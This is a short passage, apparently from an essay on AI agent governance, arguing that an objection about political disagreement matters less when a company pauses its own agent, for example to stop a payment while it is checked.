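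The objection is weaker for AI agents. A company that pauses its own software does not decide what the public may say or believe, and people who disagree about politics can still want a payment stopped while somebody checks it. The people affected may need protection from the company's mistakes, but waiting for opposing camps to agree before pausing the agent would not protect them.
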